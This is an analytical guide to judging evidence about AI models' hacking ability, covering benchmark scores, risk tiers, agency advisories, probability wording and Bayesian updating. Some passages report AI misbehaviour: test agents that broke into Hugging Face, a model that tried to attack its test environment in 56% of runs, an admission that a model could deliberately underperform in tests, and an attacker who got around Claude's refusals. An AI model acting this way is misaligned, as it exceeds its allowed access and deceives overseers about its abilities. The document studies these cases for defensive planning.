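On Zero Energy, a model succeeded when it recovered the credential for the research domain's main administrator account. An attacker with that credential could do serious damage, but the models did not have to steal any research, keep their access or disrupt the company. After a similar success at the example bank, a criminal would still have to complete further steps to make fraudulent payments.

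Partial credit can make the same runs look much better. In April, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 30% of its attempts but averaged 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A chart of average steps would place Opus 4.6 halfway to a full takeover, but an attacker who gets only halfway may have nothing to sell.

Some evaluators count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts. On Irregular's set of long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. Repeated attempts can produce large gaps like this. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

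The right figure depends on whether failing has consequences for the attacker. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws can try as often as they like, so "at least once" is a fair measure. On the bank's live network, a failed attempt may trigger an alert, so the average is the better measure.

The record should also note whether the testers checked for cheating, because a scoring program that checks only for the right answer might count cheating as a success. In July, agents being tested on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in turning software flaws into working attacks, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

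The bank should plan around the time and cost of a model's median run, because an attacker can't count on matching the fastest one. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run broke into Zero Energy in 5 hours and 18 minutes for an estimated $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

If a model often fails, the cost of each success should include the failed attempts. At $100 an attempt and 3 successes in 10, each success costs about $333. Getting a foothold, which the models on Zero Energy were given, would cost extra.

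Once the record is complete, the head of security can tell the directors that AISI found GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, can usually take control of protected systems in less than a day and for under $200 if it is already inside a small, well-configured Windows network that nobody is monitoring. That is a large advance since April, when the best model completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network where AISI had planted a route. The result does not show that the model could break into the bank's network from outside or avoid being stopped by the bank's security team.

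### When a test becomes too easy

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. A bank that tracked progress by this score alone would see no change as models continued to improve.

OpenAI also worried about contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's answers during training. People publish explanations of known flaws, so a model may remember an attack it could not have worked out. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score as 39.0%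 on the new version and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

The recent flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not show that the model had memorized most of the old answers. Because 39% of 20 is 7.8, the score must average several attempts at each flaw or include partial credit. The score is also imprecise because there were only 20 flaws. A model that solved 8 of 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%.

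The 39% score is not reassuring either, because GPT-6 Astra discovered two unreported flaws during the test and used them in an attack. For a defender, that may matter more than the percentage.

Zero Energy is now saturated for the Astra models as well. Both succeeded in every completed run, so success rates can't show which is better, but the time and cost fields still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 36% as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 39% as much.

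### Why risk tiers are not a common scale

Developers often summarize their test results by assigning a model to a risk tier. A model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" tier in either of two ways, so two models with the same rating may be dangerous in different ways. Thesis9 reports that AISI's results on Zero Energy support the rating because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target. OpenAI's own evidence included tests in which GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

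A tier can also cover a wide range of ability. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for hacking, the tier below Critical, in February 2026. It put GPT-5.6 Sol in the same tier when it released that model in July, so a bank that watched only the tier would have seen no change over those five months.

The rating depends on how sure a developer wants to be. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and believed the model met the threshold. A claim record should keep the exact wording, because "cannot rule out" may reflect a lack of evidence as much as a dangerous model.

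In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set formal capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research. For hacking, it promised testing and expert advice but set no formal threshold, so the policy had no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical".

The companies' decisions about release are not comparable either. In AISI's first tests, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same on expert capture-the-flag tasks (71.4% and 68.6%), according to gentic.news. Yet OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic released a stronger version of Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The example bank can include a comparison of the two models only because AISI gave them the same tasks. It should record a tier as the developer's own judgment and base comparisons on shared tests where they exist.

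### Two findings about hardened targets

In September, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into the institute's hardened network in every completed run. Someone reading only these conclusions might think that one of the evaluators was wrong or the model had improved in between.

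Judging by the claim records, a simpler explanation is that the two evaluators tested models against different targets. Irregular's main test used current versions of individual software and hardware products, and some challenges required the model to discover a new flaw. AISI's range was a whole network, where a model that fails against one service can try another. AISI's models also had the unintended foothold, and some of the usual Windows protections were off.

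Irregular also made a test easier for the model by switching off a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The attack that GPT-6 Astra found there would therefore not have been enough against an ordinary installation. OpenAI reported that the model got through a hardened browser's sandbox in tests led by experts. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", so it is unclear whether that browser would have qualified, and the experts may have given the model help it did not have in Irregular's tests.

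The two findings don't contradict each other. For the example bank, AISI's result is more relevant to its internal Windows network, while Irregular's is more relevant to the individual products it buys and keeps up to date. The bank would be wrong to feel reassured about its network by Irregular's conclusion, because the connections between well-protected products can still be weak.

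## Tracing an advisory back to its evidence

Advisories are harder to record than tests. An evaluator usually describes what it did, but an agency may put an incident count, a prediction and an order to install updates in the same paragraph and give evidence for only one of them. Before the example bank uses an advisory in its estimate, the head of security has to separate these statements and find out where each came from.

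### Why strong advice can go with a small probability

An agency weighs the total harm across all the organizations it serves. Suppose it urges 1,000 companies to take a certain type of system off the internet, which would cost each of them £5,000, or £5 million in total. If nobody acted, ten of them would suffer break-ins costing £2 million each, or £20 million in total. The agency is right to give the advice, and to word it strongly so that busy managers don't ignore it. But the average company's chance of a break-in was only 1%, and readers couldn't have inferred that from the urgent wording.

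The average company should still follow the advice, because spending £5,000 avoids an expected loss of £20,000. A company whose system holds nothing of value might reasonably decide not to.

### Facts, judgements, forecasts and instructions

An advisory can contain four kinds of statement. The examples below come from the NCSC's annual review of 3 November 2026, as Constantin (2026) described it in *NCSC annual review*, and from the NCSC's post of 1 December, as KBY Technologies reported it.

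| Kind of statement | Example | How the bank can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to 31 August 2026 and rated 80 as nationally significant | As data, once the bank knows what the NCSC counted |
| Judgement about the present | China highly likely intends to use AI against critical infrastructure | As an expert opinion with a stated probability |
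| Forecast | Open models will likely reach a hacking ability comparable to that of the latest models during 2027 | As a dated prediction to check later |
| Instruction | Patch internet-facing systems within hours, not days | To decide what to do, but not as evidence of how likely an attack is |

Even the observed facts may be weak evidence about AI. The 1,831 reports cover attacks of every kind, and the NCSC found that most of the successful attacks used familiar methods. At large organizations, 88% of incidents began with one of four methods: exploiting a public-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. Attackers can use all four with or without AI. The count also stops at the end of August, so it can't show whether attacks increased in the autumn.

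A single story can mix observations, judgements and hypotheticals. The review describes an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. The attack itself is an observed event. The UK and the EU judge that a unit of Russia's FSB security service carried it out. The NCSC's figure of 500,000 people losing power describes what could have happened if the attack had worked.

News reports can also add their own advice to an agency's. After reporting the NCSC's instructions, KBY Technologies suggests that companies list every internet-facing service they can't patch within a day. A hurried reader could easily record that one-day limit as the NCSC's deadline.

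### What "likely" means

British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, to give words such as "likely" a numerical meaning. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the NCSC in May 2025, states that the NCSC's assessment team uses the yardstick for every judgement and prediction.

| Term | Approximate probability |
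|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The gaps between the bands are deliberate, because analysts can rarely tell a 77% chance from a 79% one. Other countries use different scales. The US intelligence agencies' standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance, so the word has no single definition in a joint British and American statement.

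Without a scale, even the people who write a phrase may disagree about what it means. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official had understood a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

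Publishing a scale only partly solves the problem. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines its probability words in a table. Readers placed the words closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the table. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when the sentence itself included the numbers. The head of security should therefore write "highly likely (80–90%)" in every paper for the directors and not rely on a table at the back.

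"Unlikely" needs particular care, because on the yardstick it still means a chance of about three in ten. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027. A bank that ignored the possibility would have been poorly prepared for 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face on its own and two models solved Zero Energy. Neither event quite settles whether the forecast was right, since the first began as a developer's test and the second took place in an undefended simulation. But the NCSC had warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely", and by December 2026 it considered any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

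A claim judged highly likely may also be vague. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from January 2024, judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. A 1% increase in both would have made that true, so the bank could not have used this judgment to decide whether to double its security budget.

Forecasts can have conditions too, and quoting a forecast without its condition changes its meaning. In May 2025 the NCSC said there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defenders improved their protection slowly or not at all.

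### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of AI-enabled hacking and how it may develop by 2028. It draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. An outsider can trace the public evidence but not the classified intelligence. The bank should attribute the assessment's judgements to the NCSC and enter "evidence partly classified" in the field for missing information.

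The annual review, published the same month, contains the forecast that drew the most attention. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means a probability of 80% to 90%.

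The NCSC's press release for the review, *Cyber chief*, dropped the forecast's probability from its headline, which describes the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) has "will face" in its headline and "likely to face" in its summary. A director who read only the coverage could have put the probability at 100% or at 55% to 75%, and neither is what the NCSC wrote.

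The forecast also concerns the whole country, and one attack anywhere would make it true. Suppose Britain has 500 operators of critical infrastructure, all equally attractive to attackers, and attacks fall on them independently. If the chance of at least one attack is 85%, the expected number of attacks is:

−ln(1 − 0.85) ≈ 1.9

Spread over 500 operators, that is a chance of about 0.4% each for the whole period. Using 80% or 90% instead of 85% gives 0.3% or 0.5%. The number of operators is invented and real attackers do not choose at random, but an 85% chance for a country can be a very small chance for a single organization. An operator's total risk from AI is higher than 0.4%, since the forecast leaves out attacks that don't involve ransomware, such as theft and fraud.

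Three ambiguities in the wording matter. "By 2028" could mean before that year starts or before it ends, which is 14 or 26 months from November 2026. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that runs a model during the attack, or any malware written with a model's help. Attackers can also use malware in an attack that fails, so the wording could cover unsuccessful attacks.

RUSI, a London defence think tank, reports in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has also forecast that attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The ransomware forecast is about a different event, so the change from "likely" to "highly likely" does not show that the NCSC has become more worried.

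The post of 1 December is looser still, because its phrase "possible – perhaps likely" does not match any band on the yardstick, which has "realistic possibility" but not "possible". The NCSC also did not say what proportion of networks the latest models could compromise, and "could" describes a capability, not a prediction that anyone will attack. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC also warned against treating AISI's results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, and thought that attacks of this kind would likely be detectable. The chance of detection may matter more than the headline to the example bank, which has people watching its network.

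### Comparing the advisories of 2026

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued *The AI shift in cyber risk* on 22 June as an open call to action. According to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the agencies had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient, and they judged that advanced models were likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. The advisory's most quoted line, "The timeline is not years, it is months", has no probability attached. The five agencies share intelligence and agreed on a single text, so they don't count as five independent confirmations.

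In November Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase is not on the yardstick either. Martin reported that officials cited the number of flaws software makers were finding and fixing. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 in a month. These figures are good evidence that defenders can find flaws faster, but weaker evidence that attackers can.

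Financial regulators mostly give instructions. Crisanto and colleagues describe guidance from New York's Department of Financial Services on extra measures for a "heightened" threat environment. The release of a frontier model can create such an environment if it materially changes the risk. Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects boards to receive timely information on how faster attacks could affect their defenses and recovery. The European Central Bank calls frontier AI a strategic challenge for the whole firm.

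| Advisory | Main content | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement, June | AI is likely to raise cyber risk within months | The agencies' observation that AI already makes intrusions more efficient |
| NCSC annual review, November | Incident counts, and forecasts to 2028 | Reports from victims for the counts; expert judgement for the forecasts |
| NCSC post, December | The latest models may be able to compromise some British networks | AISI's test on Zero Energy |
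| New York guidance | Extra measures when the threat is heightened | A supervisor's expectation, not a measurement |
| OSFI guidance | Boards should know how faster attacks affect the bank | A supervisor's expectation, not a measurement |

Crisanto and colleagues found that the authorities were converging on similar measures, mainly by reinforcing their existing rules. This convergence is weak evidence about the size of the threat, because those rules grew out of the same international standards, which were not written with frontier AI in mind. A bank still has to meet its own regulator's expectations, however likely it thinks an attack is.

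### Many documents, few tests

Most of the evidence on what models can do in the NCSC's December post, the Bank for International Settlements paper by Crisanto and colleagues and a week of press coverage comes from AISI or a developer, though a bank that read them all might think it had a dozen sources. Crisanto and colleagues rely on AISI for the models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, how fast those scores are rising and how far open models lag behind. They rely on Anthropic for the number of flaws that Mythos Preview found, and even the figure for bugs at Cloudflare reached them through an Anthropic publication.

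A finding can lose details as others cite it. KBY Technologies connects the NCSC's forecast about open models in 2027 with AISI's finding that they trail the frontier by four to six months, while Crisanto and colleagues give AISI's estimate as four to seven months. These figures seem to come from AISI's trends report, where AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Neither KBY Technologies nor Crisanto and colleagues repeat that caution when they give the figure, although the NCSC is worried about those jumps.

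Tracing sometimes clears up a contradiction. The press reported two different scores for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. Crisanto and colleagues attribute the higher one, 3 successes in 10 attempts, to the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the two scores may belong to different models.

The paper does contain evidence from elsewhere. On ExploitGym's 898 tasks, Mythos Preview produced 157 working attacks and GPT-5.5 produced 120, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 15. These results, from a different test, support AISI's finding that the newer models are much better. The paper also cites the telecoms company Verizon, which found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches and by abusing login details in 13%. Those figures are useful evidence of how break-ins start, but they do not show that AI caused them.

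When several articles repeat the same vivid example, such as the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system, they often share one origin. The next section calculates how much less weight such repeated reports deserve.

### The 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks

Crisanto and colleagues write that "AI-enabled attacks increased by 89%" in 2025, citing CrowdStrike, but do not explain what CrowdStrike counted. The figure could include only attacks in which investigators found signs of AI, or all attacks by groups known to use AI. If a large criminal group tried a chatbot once, the second method could add hundreds of attacks that did not involve AI to the total.

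The percentage also has no starting number. A rise from 100 attacks to 189 and a rise from 10,000 to 18,900 are both 89%, but they would mean very different things for a bank.

Better detection could explain part of the increase. Suppose investigators recognized AI in 10% of the attacks that used it in 2024 and in 15% in 2025. Their count would rise by half even if the number of attacks using AI stayed the same. A real increase of 26% would then produce the reported 89% increase, because 1.5 × 1.26 = 1.89. Growth in the number of customers CrowdStrike monitors could also raise the count.

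The figure may still be right. More attackers probably did use AI in 2025, and CrowdStrike sees many intrusions that no agency hears about. But CrowdStrike also sells protection against intrusions, and the figure describes the year before Mythos Preview appeared. The head of security can record it as a vendor's count of uncertain meaning that points to an increase, but should not raise the bank's estimated chance of an attack by 89%.

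The same passage also cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to another, "a 65% increase in speed". If speed rose by 65%, the earlier average was about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65), so the time fell by about 40%, not 65%. The average covers criminal intrusions in general, not only those that used AI.

### The 75% ascribed to Claude Code

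Crisanto and colleagues also report an estimate that "75% of the remote hack activity was executed by Claude Code", Anthropic's programming agent. They introduce it with "More broadly", so a reader would likely take it to cover hacking in general. A director might then conclude that Anthropic could stop most of the world's hacking by closing accounts.

That share would be hard to measure for hacking in general. The estimate comes from a report by Gambit Security, which is also the only source for the paper's case study of a single campaign in Mexico. The 75% therefore probably describes how much of the remote activity in that campaign Claude Code carried out. The head of security should confirm this in Gambit's report and, until then, record the figure as applying only to that campaign.

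Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. The attacker directed the operation and broke into several of the agencies by hand. According to Crisanto and colleagues, standard measures such as patching and changing passwords could have addressed many of the weaknesses. The case shows that a lone attacker with commercial models could do serious damage to poorly protected organizations before Mythos Preview existed, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

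A quick plausibility check raises doubts about another number from the case. The stolen data reportedly related to as many as 195 million people, but Mexico's population is about 130 million. The total may include duplicates, people who have died or people living abroad, so the bank should not use it to work out a cost per victim.

### A short tracing procedure

The head of security traces only the claims that could change the bank's estimate or plans, because a small security team doesn't have time to trace every sentence of every advisory. The process has six steps.

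1. Copy the exact sentence, with its date, and mark it as a fact, judgement, forecast or instruction.
2. Write down the event, the period, the population and any conditions. For "AI-powered ransomware by 2028", the population is all of Britain's critical infrastructure, not one bank.
3. Put the percentage band beside any probability word, if the agency uses a published scale. If the word isn't on the scale, write "no defined probability" instead of choosing a number.
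4. Follow the citations to whoever ran the test, counted the incidents or made the judgement. Stop when the evidence is classified or unpublished, and note that.
5. Compare the original with the version that reached the bank. Look for a changed model name, a missing caveat or a percentage that has lost its denominator.
6. Write the origin on the claim record, and file it with any other claims that have the same origin. If the original can't be found in an hour or so, mark the claim "untraced" and keep its number out of the calculation.

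## Deciding how far to believe a secondhand claim

Even after tracing a claim to its origin, the example bank can't repeat the test. The head of security has to take AISI's word for what happened on Zero Energy and decide how much to infer from the result about the bank's own network. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. It goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

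Alvin Goldman (2001) took up the problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople must trust experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have evidence that the expert's reasons are good. He listed five sources of such evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
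2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' opinions of their competence, including formal qualifications
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records.

### What an outsider can judge

Outsiders can rarely check an expert's technical statements, but they can watch how disagreeing experts handle each other's objections. Goldman suggested that if one expert rebuts every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more.

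The argument over Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many hacking tests. Epoch AI replied that some of those tests had used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and that others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The two models' scores differed more on newer, harder tests. A reader who can't run any of these tests can still see that Epoch AI's explanation accounts for both the skeptics' results and Anthropic's. However, Goldman warned against relying on polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and the same warning applies to a well-designed system card.

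Goldman treated qualifications as a kind of agreement, since the people who award them endorse the holder's methods. Similarly, when the NCSC relies on AISI's test, it vouches for AISI's competence. That is useful to know, but the NCSC has not repeated the test itself.

To show why a source's interests matter, Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organizations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But 95% of company-funded studies avoided an unfavorable conclusion, so a reader learned little from any one that did. Similarly, a security company's warning about a new model is weak evidence if the company warns about nearly every model. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as OpenAI's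 admission that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, deserves more weight.

Outsiders have the most trouble detecting a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman gave the example of researchers who habitually overstate their findings to attract funding. Everyone who tests AI models for hacking ability benefits if the subject seems important, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared tendency to exaggerate.

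### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe the guru, even if the guru is usually right. Goldman proved this with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When two sources, X and Y, both support a claim, their combined ratio is:

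(chance that X supports it if true ÷ chance that X supports it if false) × (chance that Y then agrees if true ÷ chance that Y then agrees if false)

A blind follower always agrees, so the second part is 1 ÷ 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

Y's agreement can add no weight even if Y is not a blind follower. Suppose a news site repeats the most dramatic 80% of AISI's findings. It is as likely to repeat a mistaken finding as a correct one, so the second part is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is also 1. Goldman called such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds weight only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

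Sources can be dependent even if they have never been in contact. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Even if each of them discovered the method alone, their unanimous verdict on a chicken is only 90% reliable, because anyone who knew about the method could have predicted that they would agree. Two evaluators who run the same public benchmark on the same model are in nearly the same position. The second run can reveal a mistake in the first, but if the benchmark is misleading, both evaluators will be misled.

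### When partly dependent agreement still counts

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's conclusion is not true in general and gives a qualified defense of counting experts. Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people who rely on someone else may still use their own judgment, for example by checking whether that person is reliable. In that case their agreement is some evidence for the claim.

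Barnett accepts Lackey's examples but thinks they fit a more careful version of Goldman's view. Someone who checks a source might have rejected it, so nobody could have been certain in advance that the two would agree. The more likely the checker was to catch a mistake, the more their agreement supports the claim.

Barnett illustrates this with students in a logic exam who each get five out of six answers right. An onlooker who sees one student's answer should be 83% confident in it. If a second student always copies the first, the onlooker should stay at 83%. If the second student works independently and gives the same answer, the onlooker's confidence should rise to 96%.

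Now suppose the second student copies the first but corrects half of the mistakes. For every 12 questions, the first student gets ten right and two wrong. The second student repeats the ten right answers and one of the wrong ones. They agree on 11 answers, ten of which are right, so the onlooker should be 91% confident in any answer they share.

Like the student who checks, the NCSC has some means of judging AISI's result for itself. It helped review the design of Zero Energy, and it has incident reports and classified intelligence that AISI may lack. If it had thought the result was misleading, it could have said so or kept quiet. Its December post is therefore some further evidence for AISI's result, though probably not much, because an agency that fears missing a real threat may warn even when it has doubts.

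Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which can occur when people decide in turn and can see earlier decisions. Suppose two agencies issue warnings. A third has evidence that the danger is smaller but assumes the other two know more, so it issues a warning too. A fourth sees three warnings and issues its own. Every agency has behaved sensibly, yet the last two warnings add no evidence to the first two. The bank should therefore put advisories in date order and give the most weight to the early ones, unless a later one contains new observations.

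Agreement between sources is especially valuable when they have different strengths. If two experts almost never make the same mistake, an answer they agree on is very likely to be right, and Barnett shows that it can be even more reliable than one that two fully independent experts agree on. Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that consulting ten experts who think for themselves but have identical skills is like checking the same evidence ten times. After reading about a test on a cyber range, the bank would therefore probably learn more from a company that investigates real break-ins than from a second test on a similar range.

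### Updating the bank's estimate

The head of security wants to know whether the capability AISI tested would work against a network like the bank's. In the claim record, this becomes the precise claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and a foothold inside such a network, would usually take control of the network before the bank's staff stopped it.

Bayes' rule gives the way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

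odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before AISI published its result, the head of security thought the claim had a 10% chance of being true. The odds were 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. If the result was six times as probable with the claim true as with it false, the odds become 6 to 9. The new probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which is 6 ÷ 15, or 40%.

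The NCSC and the bank's regulator then each issue an advisory that relies on AISI's test, and neither does any new testing. If an analyst treated each advisory as fresh evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would wrongly rise to 54 to 9, or 86%.

Suppose a company that investigates break-ins reports that an AI agent took over a monitored network much like the bank's. The investigators worked from the victim's own records and did not rely on AISI. If their report also has a ratio of 3, the odds after AISI's test and this report are 18 to 9, a probability of 67%.

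| Evidence counted | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| AISI's test | 1 × 6 = 6 to 9 | 40% |
| AISI's test, with both advisories wrongly counted as fresh evidence | 1 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 to 9 | 86% |
| AISI's test, with a little weight for the NCSC's advisory and none for the regulator's | 1 × 6 × 1.2 × 1 = 7.2 to 9 | 44% |
| AISI's test and an independent field report | 1 × 6 × 3 = 18 to 9 | 67% |

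Evidence against a claim has a ratio below 1. If an evaluator ran the same model against a network with human defenders and the defenders usually stopped it, the ratio might be one third. A probability of 40% would then fall to 18%.

Each of these figures is the chance that the claim about the model is true, not the chance that criminals will break into the bank.

### Choosing the ratios

The 10% starting point and all the ratios above are invented, and no published source gives the right ones. To judge how much it means that one person has persuaded another, Barnett suggests asking how likely the agreement was if the argument was good and how likely it was if the argument was bad. The same questions work for any evidence, as long as the bank answers them without using the fact that the evidence turned up.

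The head of security might put the chance of AISI's result at about 90% if the claim is true, because a model that could usually beat the bank's defenders would very probably beat a network without any. A model that could not beat the bank's defenders might still have solved Zero Energy, because nobody was there to stop it. But before the test AISI had expected the range to go unsolved, which suggests that success was far from certain. If the head of security puts such a model's chance of success at 15%, the ratio is 90 ÷ 15, or 6.

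This is why a perfect score does not justify an enormous ratio. More runs would strengthen the evidence that the model can beat Zero Energy, but they wouldn't show whether it can beat the bank's staff. Errors also limit the ratio. If there is a 5% chance that the bank would have received the same report because of a mistake in the test or the write-up, the ratio can't exceed 20.

When new evidence depends on something the bank has already counted, the bank has to answer the two questions taking the earlier evidence as given. Once AISI had published its result, the NCSC was likely to issue a warning whether or not networks like the bank's were in danger. If the chance of a warning was 90% with the danger and 75% without it, the ratio is 1.2. If the regulator would pass on whatever the NCSC said, the regulator's statement has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

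Independent evidence can also be irrelevant to the claim. The NCSC's November findings about attackers using cheap models came from real incidents rather than AISI's range. But the NCSC would probably have seen the same attacks whether or not GPT-6.2 Astra could beat a well-run network, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1. It would be much higher for the claim that criminals are already using AI against poorly maintained systems.

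The NCSC's two posts also show why the bank should assign ratios to individual statements rather than to organizations. The December post relied on AISI, while the November post relied on the NCSC's own incident work. A single document can also combine sources. In their bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues took the models' test scores from AISI but counted newly published critical software flaws themselves, using a US government database.

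Some striking facts are consistent with a model being dangerous or not. Aldasoro and colleagues found that shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Many people thought investors feared that the model would make existing security products obsolete. But investors might also have expected it to help companies defend themselves, and a more dangerous world should have increased demand for protection. The fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence about whether the model was dangerous.

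Because the inputs are guesses, the bank should check how much the answer depends on them. If the starting probability is between 5% and 20%, and the ratio for AISI's test is between 3 and 12, the result is between 14% and 75%. Double counting the advisories produced 86%, which is outside even that wide range, so counting the same evidence three times distorted the estimate more than a poor guess at either number would have.

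It helps if two people choose their figures separately and then compare them. A large difference often means they have different claims in mind, or one of them knows something about the bank's network that the other doesn't.

### Checking past claims against outcomes

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Many claims about AI can be checked within months.

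A useful track record includes false alarms as well as successes. Suppose an agency issued warnings before eight of the last ten serious waves of attacks, but also in four of ten quiet periods. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then only 2 (80% ÷ 40%). If the agency had issued warnings in eight of the ten quiet periods, the ratio would be 1 and its warnings would be useless as evidence.

There are too few comparable claims about AI and hacking to calculate such ratios. But by December 2026 it was clear that people had believed some of these claims too much and others too little.

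In April Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in the ability both to find software flaws and to exploit them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's June review, which combined about fifteen benchmarks, supported the claim about exploiting flaws. Even GPT-5.5, released a few weeks after Mythos Preview, was only two to three months ahead of the earlier trend, less than half Mythos Preview's lead.

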